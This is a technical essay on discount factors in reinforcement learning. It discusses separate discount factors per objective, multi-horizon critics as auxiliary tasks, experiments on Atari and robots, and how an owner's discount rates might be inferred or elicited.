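Benchmarks usually add up rewards without discounting them, so an agent can score worse for doing what its owner wants. Suppose the fast-or-gentle robot runs for 1,000 steps. Driving fast throughout earns 1,000 units in total, while driving fast for 77 steps and gently afterwards earns 538.5. But an owner with discount factors of 0.99 for speed and 0.999 for hardware values the first policy at 100 and the second at 333.

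In a simulated investment task by Moghimi and colleagues, hyperbolic discounting made the agent more impatient, as a preference for earlier rewards should, and lowered its undiscounted score. The agent starts with a wealth of 100 and invests it over 30 periods. Halfway through, it can pay 100 for an early goal, and at the end it can pay 150 for a late goal worth twice as much. Without discounting, the agent bought the early goal in 23% of runs and the late goal in 74%. With hyperbolic discounting, it bought them in 44% and 59% of runs, and its average total undiscounted utility fell from 1,702 to 1,612. Both goals shared one discount function, so the experiment doesn't test separate discount factors.

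### Separate factors for game reward and curiosity

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* was an early test of separate discount factors for two rewards. Its agent played Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent received the game reward and a curiosity bonus, which was the error one network made when predicting the output of a second, random network. This error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent sees more states like them. Each reward had its own value head because the researchers wanted the game reward to stop counting at the end of a game and the bonus to carry over into the next one.

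When both discount factors were 0.99 and both rewards stopped counting at the end of a game, two value heads did slightly worse than one. Later experiments let the exploration bonus carry over from one game to the next. In these, raising only the game reward's discount factor to 0.999 greatly improved performance, and then raising the bonus's factor as well made it worse. This looks like good evidence for separate factors, since the second head had not helped by itself and the best of the three combinations used different factors.

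The curiosity bonus is meant to help the agent find game rewards and is not a goal in itself. The researchers judged the settings by how well the agent played. The higher discount factor may have helped simply because it let the agent learn from distant game rewards.

The result is also fragile. Each setting's score was an average of five runs, and ten new runs of the best setting gave very different scores. The researchers suspect that outliers explain most of the discrepancy, because a single choice, such as going left or right from the first room, can decide a whole run. They had also changed their code between the two experiments.

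Adding a second head can change how an agent learns even when both heads use the same discount factor. *When should agents explore?* (2021) used a factor of 0.997 for both the game reward and the same kind of bonus. It warns that the second head can act as an extra learning target, and therefore advises against directly comparing agents with and without it.

### Predicting many horizons while acting on one

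Predictions over several horizons contain information about when rewards will arrive. Suppose an agent will receive one reward now, another a step later and nothing after that. A critic with a discount factor of 0.5 predicts a return of 2, and one with a factor of 0.9 predicts 2.8. The only rewards that fit both predictions are 1 now and 2 at the next step. The first prediction alone would also fit a reward of 2 now and nothing later.

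A neural network that makes both predictions must therefore represent when rewards arrive, which may improve whichever prediction the agent acts on. Researchers call a prediction learned for this purpose an *auxiliary task*.

Fedus and colleagues tested whether their own gains came from hyperbolic preferences or from easier learning. They added their hyperbolic combination of critics to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, and ran it three times on each of 19 randomly chosen games. It beat the original Rainbow on 14 of them. They then trained a control agent that learned to predict the same horizons but chose its actions using a single exponential discount factor. The control did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the extra predictions, not from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

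The gain also depended on other parts of the learning system. When Fedus and colleagues added the extra predictions to a simpler agent, it improved on nine of ten games. But when they combined the predictions with prioritised replay, which trains more often on surprising experiences, performance fell on four of the ten. Their version averaged the surprise over all horizons. The benefit of representing preferences better should not depend on how an agent selects its training experiences, so this also suggests that the gain came from easier learning.

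In the Pathworld environment, an agent does benefit from using the right discount function. Even there, an agent with a single tuned discount factor of 0.975 chose the best path, although it estimated the paths' values poorly. The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on having roughly the right k. When k was twice the true value, its mean squared error was 0.493, only slightly lower than that of the best exponential factor. When k was half the true value, its error was 0.814, higher than that of the exponential factor.

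*Self-organization of action hierarchy and compositionality by reinforcement learning* (2019) describes another agent that chooses actions using one discount factor and learns to predict returns with others. Its designers found the extra predictions critical in their experiments, even though the agent never acted on them.

Extra factors can help even when the final objective has only one by design. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split a value function with a factor of 0.99 into parts. The first part is an ordinary value function with a short horizon. Each further part predicts how much the value increases when the horizon doubles. If V₁ is the value with factor γ₁, and W is what has to be added to get the value with the higher factor γ₂, then

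W(s) = E[ (γ₂ − γ₁) · V₁(s′) + γ₂ · W(s′) ]

For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 50 at a discount factor of 0.98 and 100 at 0.99, so W, the difference between them, is 50. The agent can learn the short-horizon part quickly and use it to learn the longer-horizon parts. Since the parts add up to the ordinary value at 0.99, the agent's preferences stay the same, and any gain must come from easier learning.

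Romoff and colleagues also proved that splitting the value changes nothing by itself when the estimates are linear and every part has the same learning rate and matching settings. The parts then always add up to exactly what ordinary learning would give. The benefit comes from treating the parts differently, for example by learning the short horizons faster.

Romoff and colleagues tested the method on nine difficult Atari games with ten runs each. One baseline used a network with the same number of outputs, which rules out network size as the explanation for any gains. On four games, the split agent scored 14% to 24% more than the better baseline, and the gains were statistically significant. On two others it did much worse, and in Zaxxon the score fell from 7,366 to 396. Rewards are rare in both games, and the researchers think relying on short-horizon estimates slowed learning. Lengthening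 the shortest horizon brought the scores back to about the baseline's level.

### Time-consistent weights on Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues changed how an agent uses its critics to choose actions, as well as how many critics it has. They trained agents with ten critics and hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. Their time-consistent agent shifts weight towards the critics that discount the future less as the game goes on, while the main baseline keeps the weights fixed, as Fedus and colleagues did. The table compares the time-consistent agent with this baseline and three others.

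| Baseline | Baseline observes the time | Games in which the time-consistent agent scored higher | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten critics, fixed hyperbolic weights | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Ten critics, fixed hyperbolic weights | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten critics, acts on the largest factor | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One critic with a factor of 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The comparison in the second row is the fairest, because both agents observe the time and differ only in their weights. Its median gain is less than half the first row's, so part of the original advantage probably came from knowing the time. The rest is unlikely to be luck, because if the two agents were equally good and the games independent, the time-consistent agent would win 33 or more games only about 1.6% of the time.

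The reason the changing weights helped is less clear. The score was the total undiscounted reward, with each reward limited in size, so it did not measure how well either agent pursued its hyperbolic objective. The time-consistent agent may have scored higher only because it becomes more patient during a game, which suits an undiscounted score. The third row is some evidence against this explanation, since an agent that always acts on its largest discount factor is patient from the start and still did worse. But that agent could not observe the time, and Moghimi and colleagues did not test one that could.

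The agent with ten critics that acts on its largest factor also beat the single-critic agent in 30 games, with a median gain of 9.6%. This comparison resembles the control by Fedus and colleagues, but here the agents differ both in how many horizons they predict and in the discount factor they act on, which is close to 0.999 for one and 0.99 for the other.

The choice of games limits what these results show about long horizons, because Moghimi and colleagues left out five particularly difficult ones, including Montezuma's Revenge. They also trained for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. They present the experiment as a test of time consistency and do not claim record scores.

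### Matching the horizon to the task

The best single factor can vary between tasks even if nobody's patience does. Samiei and colleagues trained agents with different fixed factors on three small grid worlds, with five runs each:

- In a foraging task, the agent had 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best.
- In a second task, it had to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps all worked well.
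- In a task with four rooms, it had to collect a jackpot of 36 points before it disappeared, along with eight smaller rewards. A horizon of 128 steps worked best.

The best horizon for foraging also depended on the layout. It was 16 steps when the rewards were close together and 32 when they were more spread out. The total return counts a reward equally whether the agent collects it early or late, so the score gives no reason to prefer a 16-step horizon. The short horizon evidently helped the agent learn and does not represent a time preference.

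Samiei and colleagues then trained an agent that had to find a suitable mixture of ten horizons as it moved through the three tasks in turn. Its return stayed between 36 and 40 out of 40, about as good as with the best fixed discount factors. In the foraging task, it gave most weight to horizons that had worked well on their own, and in the goal task it did so in all but two runs.

In the four rooms, however, four runs settled on one of the three best factors and five gave more weight to worse ones. The agent still learned to collect the jackpot in every run, even when an agent with the same single factor had failed. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a learned mixture has found the right horizon. The researchers also gave the agent some help with the changes of task by resetting its exploration at each switch and choosing a suitable learning rate for each task.

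Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, choose the mixture with a fixed rule instead of learning it. Their agent has five critics with factors from 0.70 to 0.99, and each one learns by ordinary Q-learning. In every state, the agent measures how clearly one action stands out from the others:

1. For each action, it takes the midpoint between the highest and the lowest critic's estimate.
2. It turns these values into probabilities, with better actions more likely.
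3. It computes the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to be 1 when all actions look equally good and close to 0 when one is clearly best. The agent's confidence is 1 minus this entropy.
4. It gives most weight to short-horizon critics when confidence is low and to long-horizon critics when confidence is high.

At a confidence of 0.2, for example, the critic with a discount factor of 0.80 gets the most weight, 41%, and the critic with a factor of 0.99 gets 4%. The agent therefore relies on short horizons early in training and on longer ones once its estimates distinguish between actions.

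Albelaihi and Altahhan compared this agent with four standard algorithms on eight tasks, with ten runs each, and gave each algorithm the factor that worked best for it. Averaged over training, the mixed agent needed 6.0% fewer steps than the best baseline on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. It needed 2.1% fewer on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Both tasks reward the agent only after a long sequence of actions. On each of the other six tasks, at least one tuned baseline did better.

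The Mountain Car results suggest faster learning more than better final behaviour. In the first 50 episodes, the mixed agent needed 366 steps on average, compared with 402 for ordinary Q-learning. In the last 50, the two were almost equal, at 136.5 and 136.2. But on Acrobot, the mixed agent was slower at first and faster at the end.

One control used the same five critics but always weighted them equally. On Mountain Car it averaged 216.50 steps, almost the same as the 216.51 steps for the best single discount factor, while the agent with changing weights averaged 203.58. The gain therefore came from the rule that sets the weights, not from having several critics. This does not contradict the results of Fedus and colleagues, because each critic in these experiments learned its own parameters on fixed features, so learning one horizon could not improve the representation that another used.

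The rule itself does not represent a time preference either. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves all preferences unchanged, but it makes the differences between actions look larger, which raises the agent's confidence and lengthens its horizon. Albelaihi and Altahhan found that large changes in the scale of rewards could noticeably affect performance, which they list as a limitation.

A version in which the critics share a neural network scored 8.5% better than a standard single-factor agent on Acrobot and 7.0% better on Mountain Car, though only the Mountain Car difference was statistically significant. Because the critics share a network, auxiliary learning may also have contributed.

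*Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning by Value Reconstruction* reports consistent gains from learned weights on simulated robots and a driving simulator. Its method also trains a network to reconstruct the sequence of rewards from the critics' values, much as in the two-critic example above. This extra learning target could also raise the score, so we can't tell from the complete method's results how much the choice of horizon contributed.

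### Tests with conflicting objectives

A test of separate preferences needs at least two objectives that people value for their own sake and with different degrees of patience. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Multi-Discounting Reinforcement Learning Based on Reward Decomposition*. They divide the reward into components and let the designer set a discount factor for each. They argue that using one factor for all components makes the problem less precise, because rewards with different physical meanings can belong to different timescales. They developed versions of their method for small finite problems, deep learning with discrete actions, and continuous control.

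Chen and colleagues report that separate discount factors let them model complex tasks more precisely and brought the agent's behaviour closer to the desired objectives. How well the agent meets those objectives is the right measure. This result supports the preference explanation if the designer fixed the factors in advance and the score discounts each component by its own factor. If the designer instead tried several combinations and kept the one with the highest total reward, the factors would be tuning settings, as in the experiments on games.

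Robotics is an obvious place to look for real conflicts between objectives, and researchers already train separate critics for robots. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) uses one critic for the task and one for energy use. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) predicts a separate value for every component of the reward, including penalties for high torque and for pushing joints towards their limits. *RobotKeyframing* (2024) separates rewards that arrive continually from those that arrive only occasionally. However, each of these papers uses a single discount factor.

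These systems could use separate factors with few changes, but their tasks might not show much difference. Energy and torque penalties usually arrive at the same step as the movement that causes them, so a shared factor distorts only decisions that trade a cost now against savings later, as with immediate charges for wear. A more informative robot task would include a battery that ages or a part that needs replacing after thousands of steps. Experiments that give such a cost its own discount factor appear rare.

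### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Such an experiment should fix the owner's discount factors before training and use them to score every agent. It should also give every agent the same opportunity to learn. For the delivery robot, each agent would observe the time and have four critics, which predict speed and hardware rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999. The agents would differ only in how they use these predictions to choose actions, so if extra predictions make learning easier, all the agents would benefit equally.

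The task should also be one where separate discount factors can improve the result by a large enough margin to detect. In the original fast-or-gentle example, the best plan is worth 517, but a single-factor agent that gives hardware more weight can drive gently throughout and get 500. Noise between training runs could easily hide that 3% difference. If a gentle step earned 0.1 units instead of 0.5, the best plan for an owner with separate factors would be to drive fast for 255 steps and gently afterwards.

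The table shows the value of each way of acting to this owner and to a second owner, who has a discount factor of 0.999 for both objectives.

| How the agent acts | Driving | Owner with 0.99 for speed, 0.999 for hardware | Owner with 0.999 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, original rewards | always fast | 100 | 1,000 |
| One factor, hardware reward raised more than tenfold | always gentle | 100 | 100 |
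| Separate factors, running weights | fast for 255 steps, then gentle | 170 | 303 |

If separate factors help because they represent preferences, the agent using them should score higher than the other agent for the first owner and lower for the second. Easier learning could not explain this reversal, because the agents and their training are the same in both columns and only the owner's preferences differ. A real experiment could use the same comparison, but it would need a harder task in which the agents have to learn how driving affects deliveries and wear.

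Training a second set of agents without the critics they don't act on would measure the benefit to learning. If an agent that acts on a single discount factor does worse without its unused critics, the extra predictions were helping it learn. Better preferences and easier learning may well both contribute, and this design would measure each separately.

The designer should also include a single-factor agent whose speed reward fades by 0.9% per step, since this describes the first owner's preferences equally well. If it matched the agent with separate factors, the experiment would support the owner's preferences but not one way of implementing them over the other. The separate-factor agent must use running weights, because with fixed weights it would drive fast forever, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the owner's separate preferences make no difference.

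## How the discount rate of each objective could be known

An experimenter can assign the owner discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, but a designer working for a real owner has to find out what the owner's factors are. Separate factors make this harder because the designer needs one for each objective, plus weights for how much a unit of speed is worth compared with a unit of wear.

### Converting between time steps

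A discount factor applies per step, so it has to change whenever the step length does. If the length changes from Δ₁ to Δ₂, the factor that expresses the same preference is

γ₂ = γ₁^(Δ₂/Δ₁)

For example, 0.99 per step at ten steps a second is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 per second.

If engineers increase the robot's control frequency from 10 to 20 steps a second and leave both discount factors unchanged, the robot in the fast-or-gentle example still switches to gentle driving after 77 steps, but those steps take 3.9 seconds instead of 7.7. To keep the owner's preferences, the engineers would have to raise the factors to about 0.9950 and 0.9995, and the robot would then switch after 154 steps. When steps vary in length, the designer can use a continuous rate. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) discounts a step of duration d by e^(−τd), where τ is the rate per unit of time.

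Rewards may need converting too. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) multiplies each reward by the step length. This is right for rewards that build up continuously, such as speed or wear, but a one-off reward, such as the fee for a parcel, should stay the same whatever the step length.

With separate discount factors, the convention for discounting the first reward also matters. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the standard return gives the first reward full weight, although in continuous time that reward arrives a step later. Multiplying the whole return by γ corrects this. With one factor, the correction changes no decision, but with two it multiplies the speed return by 0.99 and the hardware return by 0.999, so the robot switches one step earlier. The effect would be larger if each step lasted a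 day and the factors were further apart.

Converting a discount factor to a new step length preserves the preference it expresses, but can make learning worse. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated robot arm with time steps of 4 to 64 milliseconds. With SAC, a common algorithm, converting the usual factor of 0.99 from 16-millisecond steps improved results for longer steps and worsened them for shorter ones. Their goal was undiscounted reward, so the factor expressed no preference for the conversion to preserve.

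### How much errors matter

Some errors in the discount factors hardly change what the robot does. The table gives the fast-or-gentle example with different factors. The last column shows how much more valuable the best plan is than always driving gently.

| Speed factor | Hardware factor | Fast steps before the switch | Value of always driving gently | Gain from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
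| 0.99 | 0.999 | 77 | 500 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 70 | 5,000 | 16 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | 37 | 500 | 8 |
| 0.998 | 0.999 | 693 | 500 | 125 |
| 0.998 | 0.9999 | 365 | 5,000 | 80 |

The time of the switch depends on the ratio of the two discount factors. If the speed factor is 0.99, raising the hardware factor from 0.999 to 0.9999 moves the switch only from step 77 to step 70. If the speed factor is 0.998, the same change nearly halves the period of fast driving.

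The value of gentle driving, by contrast, rises tenfold in both cases. Total value is therefore a poor measure of how much an objective matters. In the second row, the owner values a fast step now at twice a gentle one, but driving gently forever is worth 5,000 and driving fast forever only 100, because the hardware objective has an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Percentage gains are similarly misleading. The best plan adds about 3% in the first row and 0.3% in the second, although the gain in units is almost the same.

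Multiplying each return by 1 − γ to make the totals comparable also changes the objective. Constant fast driving then has a value of 1 and constant gentle driving 0.5, whatever the discount factors, but the weight of speed relative to hardware rises by a factor of 10 in the first row and 100 in the second. The robot would then switch after 332 steps in the first row and 533 in the second. It is safer to set the weights by asking how much speed today is worth one unit of wear today, and to choose the discount factors separately.

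Errors in a discount factor matter more when the robot can give up something now for a lasting benefit. The service that prevents 0.01 units of wear at every later step is worth about 10 units at a hardware factor of 0.999 and 100 at 0.9999. If the robot has only one chance to get the service, an operator whose factor is 0.9999 should give up 50 units of speed for it, but one whose factor is 0.999 should not.

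Even here, the designer may not need an exact number. At the original price of five units, the service is worthwhile whenever the hardware factor is above about 0.998. A designer can calculate such thresholds for the main decisions the robot will face, and then find out only whether the owner's factor is above or below each one.

### Inferring discount factors from behaviour

The designer could perhaps learn the discount factors by observing people's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, and economists have a parallel field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and explain that a person's choices alone are not enough to infer their rewards, beliefs and discount factor together.

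Suppose the robot's operator always drives gently to avoid a repair 500 steps later. The operator may have a discount factor of 0.999 and count the repair as a loss of 10 units, or have a discount factor of 0.99 and count it as a loss of about 920. Either way, the repair counts as a loss of about 6 units now, so the behaviour is the same. More generally, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that in a standard model of choice, some set of rewards fits the observed choices exactly whatever discount factors a researcher assumes.

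Researchers often respond by assuming a factor and inferring only the rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the assumed factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The reason is that many rewards produce the same behaviour. If Φ(s) is any number attached to each state, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

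to the reward changes no decision for an agent with factor γ, because the additions at successive steps cancel. With a different factor γ′, they leave behind (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) at every step, which can be large if Φ is large. Suppose the assumed factor is 0.99, the true one is 0.999, and the inferred reward happens to include a Φ of −1,000 at the depot and 0 elsewhere. An agent that uses this reward with the true factor gets an extra 9 units for each step that ends at the depot, so it may never leave. Restricting which rewards are possible could prevent such cases, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

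#### Several experts with the same reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a researcher can recover a reward, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors. Their result covers agents that choose with some randomness, and it requires the researcher to know both factors.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, dropped the last requirement. Their experts share one reward but have different, unknown factors, like doctors who agree on what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Both of their algorithms try out sets of factors and look for a reward that makes every expert's behaviour optimal:

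- One algorithm is for experts who always take the best action. It uses linear programming to find a reward that separates each expert's actions from the alternatives as clearly as possible. It counts only states where such a separation is possible, because a simpler version could give several experts the same factor.
- The other is for experts who choose with some randomness. It looks for a reward under which the agent visits each kind of state as often as the experts do, with later visits discounted.

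Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so fewer sets of discount factors can explain all the experts' behaviour. Yao and colleagues checked this on three small simulated tasks by trying all factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Only the true factors fitted with three experts, but with two experts on the simplest task, every pair of factors was consistent with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards worked badly on new tasks.

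The algorithms were less exact than this search. On the simplest task, the first algorithm estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These were in the right order but did not match the true values. Most of the learned rewards still worked well on similar tasks. Rawat and Rust summarise the paper as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different horizons. That claim is too strong, given the results with two experts.

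The robot's problem also differs from the one Yao and colleagues study, in which several people share one reward. The robot's owner has several rewards, each with its own discount factor. Yao and colleagues leave for future work the case where both rewards and horizons vary.

#### People who change their plans

Inference is harder if people don't discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate study three kinds of agent, which correspond to precommitment, replanning and consistent planning. Each behaves differently in the gym example, so an observer has to know both how people discount and how they deal with their changing preferences.

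Suppose the observer knows all this and has unlimited data. For replanning and consistent planning, with some randomness in the choices, Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can recover the reward only up to changes like the Φ term above. That is enough to predict the same person in the same environment. But for all three kinds of agent, it is generally not enough to find the best policy under a different discount function. This is a serious limitation for a designer who wants to learn from impulsive people's behavior how to build an agent that serves their long-term interests. The proofs cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps.

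Abbring and colleagues found a related difficulty with a model in which people apply one factor, δ, to every step of delay and an extra factor, β, to everything after the present. They estimated the product βδ precisely, but β and δ separately were poorly estimated. They suggest looking instead for preference reversals and for people who pay to restrict their own later choices, since both are direct signs of a conflict between present and later selves.

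#### Adding assumptions about rewards

Economists can narrow the range of possible discount factors by making assumptions about the rewards. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) use changes that affect future rewards but not present ones. For example, if a robot's operator learned that repairs would cost twice as much next year, any change in driving today would reveal something about the operator's patience. They prove that such evidence leaves a finite set of possible factors, though not always one.

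Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use weaker assumptions, such as that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. They applied this assumption to farmers in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023, and found that the discount factor was between 0.681 and 0.848 for those who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Most studies in this field assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, but Hao and colleagues note that studies that estimate the factor often find lower values.

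Such methods could in principle estimate a separate discount factor for each of the robot's objectives, but each estimate must come from observing the people affected by that objective. A delivery company's driving may reveal how much the company discounts future repairs, but not how much pedestrians discount future injuries. Behaviour also cannot reveal the overall discount factor that historical discounting requires.

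### Facts, answers and tuning

Some discount factors can be calculated from physical facts. If a motor fails after 2,000 hours on average and the robot acts once a minute, the chance of failure is about 1 in 120,000 per step, so the discount factor is about 0.999992. If the owner is also impatient, this factor is multiplied by a second one for impatience. A project with a known end date needs a deadline instead of a discount factor, with rewards counted in full until that date.

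Other people can check the numbers used in this approach. But worn motors fail more often than new ones, so the designer should usually include wear in the state instead of relying on a constant discount factor. The designer must also avoid counting a risk twice, once in the discount factor and once in a simulator that already ends the task when the motor fails. Most importantly, a failure rate helps predict when rewards will stop, but it doesn't measure how much people care about those rewards before then, or about harms that outlast the robot, such as an injury to a pedestrian.

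The designer can ask the people the robot serves how patient they are. Experiments on time preference usually hold present payoffs fixed and vary future ones, which avoids much of the ambiguity in observed behaviour. Some health apps let users choose their horizon more directly, by setting goals for less than a year, one to two years, or longer.

If the owner is indifferent between a $90 repair today and a $100 repair in a month, the monthly discount factor is 0.9. For a robot that acts once a minute, this is 0.9999976 per step, a horizon of about 410,000 steps. Ordinary impatience about money cannot justify a factor of 0.99 or even 0.999 for such a robot, so factors that low need another reason, such as an urgent delivery or a customer who may leave.

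The main objection to asking people is that their answers are unstable. Hao and colleagues cite a review which found that discount factors vary considerably between contexts and populations. If people discount hyperbolically, a question about next month will also give a different factor from one about next year. The designer still has to decide whom to ask, since the owner, the customers and the pedestrians may answer differently.

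Tuning avoids these questions by choosing whichever factors produce the best score. It is the easiest method, and an agent may be unable to learn with a horizon of 410,000 steps anyway. But a tuned factor no longer represents a preference between earlier and later reward. Farrahi and Mahmood's best factors for SAC were 0.851 on the simulated arm and 0.9987 on a double pendulum, both with 16-millisecond steps, and 0.9227 on a real arm with 40-millisecond steps. These correspond to horizons of about 0.1, 12 and 0.5 seconds, although the goal in all three tasks was to maximize undiscounted reward. The same objection applies to mixtures of horizons that an agent learns.

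Tuning also needs a score, and to define one the designer must already have chosen how to discount each objective. If the score adds up speed and hardware rewards without discounting, the designer has decided that the owner is perfectly patient about both. If it discounts them at 0.99 and 0.999, those factors must have come from somewhere other than tuning. The designer can then keep two sets of factors, one for the owner's preferences and one for training. If training with 0.98 and 0.995 produced the robot that scored best at 0.99 and 0.999, the designer should use that robot but should not report 0.98 and 0.995 as the owner's preferences.
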